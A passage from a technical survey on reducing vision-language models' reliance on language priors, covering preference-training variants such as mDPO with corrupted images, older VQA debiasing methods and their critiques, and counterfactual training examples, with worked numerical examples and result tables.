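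In simulation, the success rate on 36 manipulation skills rose from 9.4% to 16.5% when an uninformative camera was corrupted, and from 2.8% to 6.1% when only the useful camera was intact. The rise from 12.5% to 16.4% with all cameras intact was not significant. Training with randomly missing sensors, a common remedy, did no better than the original policy in any of these conditions, so indiscriminate corruption is not enough. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the random method also lacks a term that keeps the actions consistent. Applying the same two terms to every camera, whatever its score, would test the gate more directly.

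The simulated tests also favour the method somewhat, because the researchers used the same visibility score to pick the skills and to decide which cameras counted as useless. The score also requires object outlines, which SIVA-RL does not need. The simulator supplies outlines of every object, but for the real robots' training data, people had to prompt a detection program to find the relevant objects.

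## Preference training with corrupted images

PAPO and related methods need a final answer that a rule can check. A rule can't check a detailed description of a photograph, so developers often train on preferences instead, showing the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Researchers studying preference training compared intact images with corrupted ones before PAPO did. Their main concern was hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the image.

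### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the standard method. Suppose a judge has compared two answers to the question about the four chairs, preferring "four" and rejecting "five". Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the training loss roughly as follows:

1. Assume that each response y to an input x has a reward r(x, y), and that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).
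2. Look for the model that earns the most reward while paying a KL penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a frozen reference copy. The solution is π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here π₀ is the reference model, and Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).
4. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's. Z(x) depends only on the input, which the two responses share, so it cancels.

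Putting the model under training, π, in place of π\* gives the loss:

L = −ln σ( β ln[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Training starts from the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

### Satisfying the loss without the image

For a vision-language model, x contains both the image and the question. The loss compares two responses to the same image, but it never compares the same response across two images. Suppose the question is how many chairs are in a room, the preferred answer is "four", and the reference model gives "four" a probability of 0.5 and "five" 0.3. Moving these to 0.8 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.618 at β = 0.1, whether the model has counted the chairs or has learned to favour "four" for every room. Training on photographs for which "five"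 is the preferred answer would counteract that bias. But preferred and rejected responses often differ in wording and style too, and a model can learn those differences from the text alone.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested how much images contribute to preference training. They used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well or slightly better. The comparison has limited power because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, leaving little improvement for the images to explain. It also doesn't measure how much the trained model relies on an image when it answers.

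Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured dependence more directly. They gave models an image with a helpful caption, then computed how much the preference for the correct response weakened when they removed the caption. After training with DPO or either of two variants, the change was close to zero for most examples. They never removed the image, so this result only covers dependence on the caption.

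### Making the image the only difference

The method in *MDPO*, called mDPO, adds a comparison in which the response stays fixed and the image changes. Let y be the preferred response, m the intact image and m′ a corrupted one. The conditional term treats m as the preferred condition for y and m′ as the rejected one:

L_cond = −ln σ( β ln[π(y | m)/π₀(y | m)] − β ln[π(y | m′)/π₀(y | m′)] )

Both sides of the preference pair have the same question, so only the image can distinguish them. The corrupted image is a random crop that apparently keeps less than 20% of the original.

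There are two ways to lower this loss: make the response more likely with the intact image, or make it less likely with the crop. A model can even let both probabilities fall, provided the second falls further. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues observed that preferred responses often lost probability during training. They therefore added an anchor:

L_anchor = −ln σ( β ln[π(y | m)/π₀(y | m)] − δ )

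With δ = 0, mDPO's setting, this loss rises when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, which discourages the drop but does not prevent it. mDPO's total loss is the equally weighted sum of the DPO loss, the conditional term and the anchor.

Suppose the reference is the shortcut model from the chairs example, and β is 0.1, as in the experiments:

| Model after training | "four", intact | "four", cropped | Conditional loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
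|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Grounded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 1.336 |
| Less sure of "four" everywhere | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.728 | 1.352 |
| Misled by the image | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.753 | 0.750 | 1.502 |

The model that has lost half its confidence in the right answer scores better than the grounded one on the conditional term alone, but adding the anchor reverses that order.

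The conditional term measures improvement over the reference, so it sets no target level of sensitivity. If training started from the grounded model, the loss would again begin at 0.693 and would reward further increases in sensitivity.

### The conditional term and PAPO's KL term

Both terms depend on the ratio of a response's probability given the intact image to its probability given the corrupted one. They differ in where the response comes from and how they use the ratio.

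| | mDPO's conditional term | PAPO's KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Response | a preferred response from the dataset | whatever the model has just written, right or wrong |
| Quantity | the log-ratio, minus the reference model's log-ratio | the log-ratio, averaged into a KL divergence |
| Largest possible gain | 0.693 per pair, starting from the reference | unlimited |
| Data | images, questions and preferred responses | images and questions, plus an answer key for the main reward |

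Because the dataset supplies a good response, the conditional term penalises a model that the image misleads, while a KL term would reward it. The fixed text also prevents the model from raising its score by writing unpredictable strings, which is how PAPO's runs collapsed.

Despite its bound, L_cond acts on short answers almost like an unbounded term over any realistic range. The pressure to widen the gap is β · σ(−u), where u is the quantity inside the brackets of L_cond, and at β = 0.1 the gap must grow by 11 nats to halve that pressure. That is 0.11 nats per token for a description of 100 tokens, but for a one-word answer the ratio would have to grow 59,049-fold.

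Like PAPO's term, the conditional term doesn't ask for stability under harmless changes.

### What mDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, both small models by 2024 standards. Object HalBench and AMBER measure how often a model's descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image. AMBER also measures the share of the objects in the image that the model mentions.

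| Model | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, % hallucinating | AMBER, % hallucinating | AMBER, % of objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Bunny's descriptions cover fewer real objects after mDPO, so part of the drop in hallucinations may come from the descriptions containing less. LLaVA is better evidence that mDPO reduces hallucination, because its descriptions cover about as many real objects as before training and still contain fewer hallucinations.

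About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench, with Bunny as the base model, comes from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image. Bunny scored 1.50 on these with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about attributes such as colour, it scored 3.92 before preference training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. The benchmark has 96 questions, so each type has only about a dozen.

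The ablations support using the two new terms together. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding only the conditional term raised it to 2.50. Adding both raised it to 2.96. This fits the arithmetic above, where the conditional term without an anchor favours a model that has become less confident in the right answer.

The hallucination rate on Object HalBench also depended on the choice of rejected image. It was 27.0% with the small crops and 33.7% with crops of 20–50%. An unrelated image gave 40.7%, presumably because a model can tell that the picture is wrong without looking closely. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the conditional term to audio, using a degraded recording instead of a cropped image.

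### Two objections

Some later work questions mDPO's derivation. The partition function cancels in DPO because both responses share an input. In the conditional term the inputs differ, so Z(m) and Z(m′) remain, but mDPO leaves them out. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out how this affects training. The exact loss would be −ln σ(u + c), with c = β ln[Z(m)/Z(m′)]. Since c doesn't depend on the model's parameters, it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. For example, at u = 0, a c of 1 would reduce a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.27. mDPO's term is therefore a workable contrastive loss, but it doesn't follow from DPO's theory.

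Their own method, SymMPO, restores the cancellation. It pairs each image with a similar one that has its own correct response, and trains the model to prefer each image's own response to the other's. With LLaVA-1.5 7B and the same 21,400 prompts, accuracy on AMBER's questions was 71.3% for DPO, 80.6% for mDPO and 82.6% for SymMPO. But on Object HalBench, DPO hallucinated in 12.9% of responses, mDPO in 19.9% and SymMPO in 19.5%, so mDPO's advantage over DPO on that benchmark did not hold with different training data. The researchers attribute the Object HalBench results to noise about fine details in their preference data, but DPO was trained on the same preferences.

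The more practical objection to the crops comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that a model can learn to reject images that look damaged without connecting any detail to the text. The same could happen with PAPO's black patches. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, add that a description often remains partly true of a crop, and that cropping removes the surroundings that lead a model to guess. They instead mask a single object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and keep the images in which a model still reports it at least five times in ten. They then apply the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of responses to the masked image. With this loss, a model can still learn to mention sinks in kitchens less often, whether or not the picture shows one.

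### Images that differ in one detail

Wu and colleagues' method, S-VCO, uses pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. Suppose one photograph shows four chairs and an edited copy shows three. Training makes "four" more likely with the original than with no image, and less likely with the copy than with no image. It does the same for "three" with the images swapped. Rejecting any image that looks edited would therefore help a model with "four" but hurt it with "three". A model could still learn to pair edited-looking images with the less usual answer, which would require little counting.

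The dataset has about 11,000 pairs. The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model across nine measures:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-Interleave 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary preference data | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO, ordinary preference data | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, paired images | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO, paired images | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, paired images | +12.2% | +8.6% |

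Plain DPO gains a lot from the new data, even though its loss never compares two images. Without the swapped half, S-VCO's gain on LLaVA-Interleave drops from 8.6% to 6.0%. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks. mDPO's poor result for LLaVA-1.5 on the paired images may be due to its learning rate, which was a tenth of that used for the other methods.

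Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, reran these methods with two kinds of contrasting image: synthetic ones generated from scratch, and edited copies of the originals. Their own method, IC-VCO, puts both images in one prompt and tells the model which to describe. The competing responses then share an input, and the partition function cancels. The overall scores across five benchmarks were:

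| Method | LLaVA-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

S-VCO's large lead over mDPO disappears here. Edited images help every method, though often by less than a point. The anchor losses that IC-VCO keeps from mDPO are still useful, since removing them lowers the score by 2.2 points, more than removing any other part that the researchers tested. But on AMBER's questions about relations between objects, IC-VCO training with the edited images lowered LLaVA-Interleave's score from 74.51 to 70.47. Only 828 of the 19,453 edits concerned relations.

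### Editing images to fit the model's mistakes

In these datasets, the edits may test distinctions that the model already makes reliably. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's own errors. If the model tends to answer "five" for the four chairs, an image generator adds a chair so that "five" becomes correct. Another model and human reviewers then check the edit. Training computes the probability of each answer given each image, and rewards the model both for choosing the right answer to an image and for matching an answer to the right image. The second comparison serves the same purpose as mDPO's conditional term, but without a reference model.

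The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and compared objectives on the same data. Besides HallusionBench, they tested it on MMVP, which gives credit only if the model is right about both images in a pair, and CV-Bench, a test of general visual skills.

| Training | HallusionBench | MMVP pairs | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.95 | 63.33 | 82.16 |
| fine-tuning on matched images and answers | 73.16 | 68.67 | 82.85 |
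| DPO | 67.67 | 74.00 | 78.81 |
| GRPO | 74.31 | 70.00 | 82.16 |
| DreamRealm | 78.21 | 74.67 | 82.89 |

DPO scores within one pair of DreamRealm on MMVP, but it leaves the model worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. The choice of edits matters as much as the objective. When the edits didn't take the model's errors into account, training with DreamRealm's objective gave a HallusionBench score of 69.35, below that of the untrained model. The errors are also partly specific to one model. Training on the same images raised the HallusionBench score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 4.3 points, but that of InternVL3.5-8B by only 0.7.

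## Removing what the question alone predicts

Mostly from 2018 to 2020, researchers estimated what could be predicted from the question alone, without the image, and tried to keep that prediction out of the answer. Their models chose from a fixed list of a few thousand answers and learned from a single dataset, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But current methods still use the same kind of subtraction, and two critical studies from 2020 raise doubts that also apply to newer sensitivity terms.

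### A test set with different answer frequencies

An ordinary test set rewards a language prior because it has the same common answers as the training set. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that reward with VQA-CP (visual question answering under changing priors). They pooled the questions of an existing dataset and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if the answer to both is "white". They then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. As a result, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

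Most later papers use VQA-CP v2, which has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. It rearranges VQA v2, the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues, in which each question comes with two similar images that have different answers. A baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scored 32.06 on VQA v2 and 8.76 on VQA-CP v2. The score of SAN, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.02 to 24.96. Both datasets use the same kind of images, so harder images can't explain the drop.

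### An opponent that sees only the question

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a second network to the model's internal encoding of the question. This adversary tries to answer from the encoding alone, while the question encoder learns to make it fail:

min (model) max (adversary)  L_VQA − λ · L_Q

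L_VQA is the ordinary loss and L_Q is the adversary's loss. Suppose that 85% of the training photographs for the chairs question show four chairs and 15% show three. An adversary that has learned these frequencies has an average loss of 0.42 nats. If the encoding changes so that the adversary can only guess between three and four, its loss rises to 0.69. With λ = 0.15, the weight used for SAN, the objective falls by 0.04.

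A good model's question encoding should still reveal, however, that "how many" calls for a number. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a large λ removes even this information, so they added a second term that rewards the encoder when the full model's answer has lower entropy than the adversary's. If the adversary gives "four" a probability of 0.85 and the full model gives it 0.9, the difference in entropy is 0.10 nats. Like the later sensitivity term, this term rewards confidence gained from the image.

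Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, found that their adversary had serious side effects. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.80 to 42.33, but accuracy on held-out questions from the training distribution fell from 67.76 to 56.90. The adversary also made training unstable, and unless it was introduced gradually, it lowered the VQA-CP score too. The trained models often ignored important words in the question and reacted to whatever was prominent in the image.

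### Letting a second branch learn the prior

Two methods from 2019 run a question-only branch alongside the main model during training and discard it afterwards. If the branch already supplies the prior over answers given the question, training rewards the main model less for learning it.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a bias-only model, which for VQA-CP sees only the question type. Their simplest combination, the bias product, multiplies its probabilities b by the main model's probabilities p and rescales the result:

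p̂ = softmax( ln p + ln b )

Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives "four" and "three" 0.5 each, while b gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The combined probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. Each photograph of four chairs pushes the main model's score for "four" up by 0.15, and each photograph of three chairs pushes it down by 0.85. Weighted by how often they occur, the two pushes cancel, so training doesn't push the main model to learn that four is the usual number. Ordinary training would push it towards "four" by a net 0.35.

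The bias product raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18 to 39.93. The formula assumes that the biased features carry no information about the rest of the example once the answer is known. When that assumption fails, the main model can learn where the bias is unreliable and compensate for it. In a synthetic test with three classes and a hint that had become random, a model trained this way gave the hinted class an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%.

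Learned-Mixin adds a weight g, which the main model computes for each example:

p̂ = softmax( ln p + g(x) · ln b )

This raised the score to 48.69. The model can still defeat the method by setting g to zero and learning the prior itself, so Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty:

R = w · H( softmax( g(x) · ln b ) )

In the chairs example, the entropy H falls from 0.69 nats at g = 0 to 0.42 at g = 1 and 0.14 at g = 2, so the penalty favours large weights. With the penalty, the score reached 52.05.

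A weight above 1 can overcorrect. If the main model can't see the photograph, training drives the combined probabilities towards the true frequencies, which makes p proportional to b^(1−g). At g = 1, the main model gives each answer 0.5, but at g = 2 it gives "four" 0.15 and "three" 0.85, which swaps their probabilities in the training distribution. Clark and colleagues print the weights for eight sample questions. Two exceed 1 without the penalty, and seven do with it. Their program treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it may not match this calculation exactly, but the error should be in the same direction.

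Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, multiply scores instead of probabilities. For each answer a, the question-only branch produces a number m(a), and a sigmoid turns it into a mask between 0 and 1:

s′(a) = s(a) · σ(m(a))

Here s is the main model's raw score before the softmax. The table compares the methods for a main model that doesn't yet score either answer above the other. For RUBi, it uses raw scores of 2 for both answers and masks of 0.8 and 0.2.

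| Combination | "four" during training | Loss, photo of four chairs | Loss, photo of three chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| main model alone | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| bias product | 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
| Learned-Mixin, g = 2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.50 |
| RUBi | 0.77 | 0.26 | 1.46 |

All three reduce the loss on the usual photograph and raise it on the unusual one. In RUBi's formula, shrinking a negative score towards zero raises it, so with raw scores of −2, the same mask would favour "three". The worked example in *RUBi*, about the colour of a banana, avoids this problem because its numbers match a multiplication of probabilities.

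RUBi raised its base model's accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%. Resampling the training questions so that every answer was equally common within each question type alone raised it to 42.11%, achieving over two-fifths of that gain. Cadene and colleagues also compared the model's attention with maps of where people looked. Despite RUBi's large gain in accuracy, the correlation barely changed, rising from 0.431 to 0.443, and for another base model it fell slightly.

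### Subtracting the question's direct effect

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) object that discarding the question-only branch loses useful context along with the bias. When a question asks what colour a banana is, the expectation that bananas are yellow can mislead a model, but limiting the answer to colours helps. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its effect when the model answers.

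The model has three branches, which score each answer from the question (z_q), the image (z_v) and both together (z_k). One version adds the scores and takes the logarithm of a sigmoid. To estimate the question's direct effect, the program replaces the other two scores with a learned constant c, the same for every answer. It then chooses the answer with the largest difference:

ln σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − ln σ(z_q + 2c)

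For a photograph of three chairs, let z_v and c be zero:

| | "four" | "three" |
|---|---|---|
| z_q, question alone | 2 | 0 |
| z_k, question and image | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| first term | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| second term | −0.13 | −0.69 |
| difference | −0.14 | 0.32 |

The first term alone would select "four", while the difference selects "three".

This formula can also overcorrect. The logarithm of a sigmoid never exceeds zero, so "four" can gain at most 0.13, however clearly the photograph shows four chairs. If such a photograph gave "four" a z_k of 1.5 and "three" a z_k of 0.5, the differences would be 0.10 for "four" and 0.22 for "three". The model would then answer "three".

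CF-VQA also depends heavily on the constant. When Niu and colleagues replaced the constant with values based on how often each answer appears in the training data, the score on VQA-CP v2 fell from 55.05 to 38.06, slightly below the unmodified model's score.

### Teaching the model where to look

Two other methods use human guidance about which image regions matter. HINT, from *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019), uses maps of the regions people consider important. It measures how sensitive the correct answer's probability is to each region, and penalises the model if its ranking of regions differs from the human one. SCR, from *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019), needs only a division into important and unimportant regions. It penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one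 does, or if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

The next table compares accuracy on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2, with the change from each method's base model in brackets. "Other" questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number. UpDn, S-MRL and Pythia are base models. Most figures come from the comparison by Niu and colleagues, whose numbers for Learned-Mixin differ slightly from those originally reported.

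| Method and base model | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, "other" | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with entropy term, UpDn | 41.17 (+1.43) | 35.48 (−10.57) | 62.75 (−0.73) |
| Adversary of Grand and Belinkov, Pythia | 42.33 (+3.53) | 40.76 (−3.83) | 51.92 (−11.35) |
| RUBi, S-MRL | 47.11 (+8.65) | 43.18 (−0.02) | 61.16 (−1.94) |
| Learned-Mixin, UpDn | 48.78 (+9.04) | 45.58 (−0.47) | 63.26 (−0.22) |
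| Learned-Mixin with penalty, UpDn | 52.01 (+12.27) | 46.97 (+0.92) | 56.35 (−7.13) |
| CF-VQA, UpDn | 53.55 (+13.81) | 44.97 (−1.08) | 63.54 (+0.06) |
| CF-VQA, S-MRL | 55.05 (+16.59) | 45.61 (+2.41) | 60.94 (−2.16) |
| HINT, UpDn | 46.73 (+6.99) | 45.88 (−0.17) | 63.38 (−0.10) |
| SCR, UpDn | 49.45 (+9.71) | 48.02 (+1.97) | 62.20 (−1.28) |

Grand and Belinkov's adversary and the entropy penalty reduce accuracy on VQA v2 the most. RUBi, SCR and one version of CF-VQA lose one or two points, and the rest lose less than one. The middle column is more worrying, because nearly all the gains come from yes/no and number questions, where a model can guess. The unmodified UpDn gets 42% of the yes/no questions right, which is below chance, so it could improve a good deal just by no longer relying on the prior.

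### Irrelevant regions worked as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR work by directing the model to the right regions. They trained UpDn with the human importance scores, with those scores inverted, and with random scores. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was:

| Regions that training favours | HINT | SCR |
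|---|---|---|
| none (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| random, new in each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between kinds of region were not statistically significant. The versions of HINT trained on relevant and on irrelevant regions were both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the test questions, so they seem to have improved in much the same way.

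Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to a poorer fit to the training data. UpDn scored 84.0 on the VQA-CP training questions, while the HINT and SCR variants scored between 69.6 and 75.9. A model that fits the training data less closely learns less of its prior, which helps when the test reverses that prior. To check this, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The model scored 48.9 on the test questions when this loss was applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

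The human guidance had some effect on which regions influenced the models' answers. When the models were trained with relevant regions, the most influential region was among the three most relevant more often than with the other kinds of regions, but still for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

This control would also be useful for the newer methods. PAPO's random masks worked as well as masks aimed at important patches, but this is a weaker test because a random mask over 60% of an image still hides much of the evidence. Masking only irrelevant patches would be closer to the control Shrestha and colleagues used.

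### Gains from turning the prior upside down

VQA-CP puts each combination of question type and answer in either the training set or the test set, but not both, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), who include all three critics of HINT and SCR, showed how much a method can gain from exploiting this. One of their baselines ignores the image and picks answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their training frequencies. It answered 83.25% of the yes/no questions and 49.30% of the number questions correctly, more than any published method they compared, but scored almost zero on the remaining questions.

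They also criticised how researchers measured progress. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most groups chose their settings on the test set. Clark and colleagues openly said they tuned their entropy penalty this way. To check that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, researchers usually trained a second copy on VQA v2. The answers there are more balanced, so a method that works by inverting the prior has little effect. The last column of the earlier table has this flaw.

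Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained model on both distributions:

| Method | VQA-CP v2 test | Held-out training questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| UpDn, top answer removed | 40.61 | 30.90 | 31.84 |
| random-image term, weight 5 | 51.15 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| random-image term, weight 12 | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

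The second row comes from a deliberately absurd method that never gives the model's most probable answer. It still beats the unmodified model on the VQA-CP test.

The random-image term pairs each question with an image from another question and lowers the probability of the original answer. It closely resembles a sensitivity term, since it penalises giving the same answer without the image that supported it. At a weight of 12, it raises the test score by 16.6 points and lowers the score on the held-out questions by 10.5, but the retrained copy loses only 2.7. At a weight of 5, accuracy on "other" questions rises from 43.95 to 45.99 on the test and falls from 55.66 to 53.40 on the held-out questions. Teney and colleagues interpret this as some real improvement in generalisation, though much less than the overall score suggests.

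CF-VQA's results show the same pattern. The S-MRL version gets 90.6% of the yes/no questions right on the VQA-CP test, but only 66.2% on held-out training questions. A learned preference for answers that were rare in training would produce a gap in that direction, but a better reading of the images would not.

### Replies and later tests

Guidance about regions may still be useful despite the results of Shrestha and colleagues. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models receive features from an object detector rather than the image itself, and that the detector often misses or mislabels the relevant object. Training a model to rely on a region can't help much if the features for that region don't contain the answer. Once they corrected for this in the evaluation, grounding methods became much more effective.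 Their findings support further work on such methods but don't explain why random regions had produced the original gains.

Later benchmarks avoided reversing the prior. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) left GQA's training set unchanged. It divided the evaluation questions into narrow groups, such as the colour of roses, and scored common and rare answers separately. Blue is a rare answer for roses but a common one for violets. The same trained model gets both scores, and a validation set divided the same way lets researchers choose settings without using the test set. None of the seven models and three bias-reduction methods tested did well on the rare answers.

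A question-only branch also can't represent a shortcut that uses the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that link words and detected objects to an answer. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, "tennis" is right in 98% of 667 cases. The rule fails when someone asks which sport the field in the background is for. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found combine words with objects. Most bias-reduction methods did not significantly improve results on questions where such rules fail, and they often lowered overall accuracy. The models in *CounterCount* that recognised an animal and recalled its usual number of ears relied on a shortcut of this kind. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) also describe shortcuts beyond the question in their benchmark paper, *Language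 Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*.

### Subtraction in current models

VQA-CP doesn't suit current vision-language models because they learn their priors from large collections of text and images, and the benchmark doesn't control how often each answer appears there. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the answer a model gives without the image as its prior, and count how often the model keeps that answer when the image contradicts it.

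Language priors still affect these models. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports ten selected cases in which the researchers reworded a caption without changing its meaning. In one, the new wording lowered the prior probability of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer for the same image changed from "nose" to "face".

Most recent successors to CF-VQA also operate at inference time, and they need no retraining. *Residual Decoding* (2026) measures the image's contribution by dividing a response's probability given the image and text by its probability given the text alone. Ranking answers by this ratio alone can select the wrong one. Suppose a photograph of four chairs raises the probability of "four" from 0.85 to 0.90 and that of "three" from 0.05 to 0.08. The ratios are 1.06 and 1.6, so "three" would rank first. The same overcorrection occurs in CF-VQA.

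Several methods limit the subtraction. *MAGIC* (2026) argues that the usual procedure, which reruns the model on a blank or noisy image and subtracts the resulting scores, removes some of the image's contribution along with the prior. Its method corrects an answer only when the model's decision is close, and keeps the correction only if it makes the decision clearer. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) estimates the prior by weakening attention to the image in the model's first layer, and subtracts this estimate when it conflicts with the normal prediction. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) hides only the small regions of the image that many layers attend to.

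In robotics, *LangForce* (2026) also uses two branches during training, but its prior branch sees the image instead of the instruction, because a robot can often guess what to do from the scene alone. That branch's loss updates only the part of the network that produces movements, which keeps the shared vision-language model from learning the shortcut. RUBi similarly kept its question-only loss from changing the question encoder.

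## Counterfactual training examples

The methods that subtract a language prior change how the model learns from the training data but leave the data unchanged. Researchers can also change the data so that relying on the prior no longer helps. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example, altered to change the correct answer or remove the evidence for it.

Suppose again that 85% of the training photographs for the chairs question show four chairs and the rest show three. A model that ignores the photographs can reach an average loss of 0.42 nats by learning these frequencies. An editor then adds an edited copy of every photograph to the training set, removing a chair if there were four and adding one if there were three. Both answers are now equally common, so the lowest average loss for a model that ignores the photographs rises to 0.69 nats, while a model that counts the chairs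 can still get close to zero. Even without a sensitivity term, the ordinary training loss now penalises ignoring the photographs more heavily. Each edited copy also has a definite answer, whereas PAPO's term rewards any difference between two outputs.

### Removed evidence, changed answers and preserved answers

Altered examples differ in what should happen to the answer:

| Alteration | Chairs example | Target | Intended lesson |
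|---|---|---|---|
| evidence removed | black out the chairs | no answer | don't answer from the question alone |
| answer changed | edit out one chair | "three" | follow the evidence |
| answer preserved | dim the photograph | "four" | ignore harmless changes |

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) creates counterfactual text examples by editing the evidence paired with a claim. Deleting the relevant information changes the label to "not enough info", while appending a distracting sentence leaves the label unchanged. The paper adds both versions to the training set. *CoCoGEC* (2026) applies answer-preserving changes to grammar correction by altering the words around an error without introducing new errors.

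Removing evidence is the easiest of these alterations because a program can do it without producing a realistic new scene. But it only teaches the model which answer not to give.

### Hiding the objects that matter

Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing (CSS), introduced by Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, makes evidence-removed examples without human labels. It suits the older models that receive a list of detected objects and score each possible answer separately. For the chairs question, it works like this:

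1. The program compares the names of the detected objects with the nouns in the question and answer, and keeps the closest matches.
2. It scores each of these objects by its contribution to the correct answer. The score is s = Σ ∂P("four")/∂v, summed over the numbers v that describe the object. A high score means that strengthening the object's features would make "four" more likely.
3. It takes the highest-scoring objects, adding one at a time until their share of the total of exp(s) passes 65%. These are the critical objects.
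4. It shows the model only the critical objects. If "four" is among the model's top answers, the program removes "four" from the target for the remaining objects.
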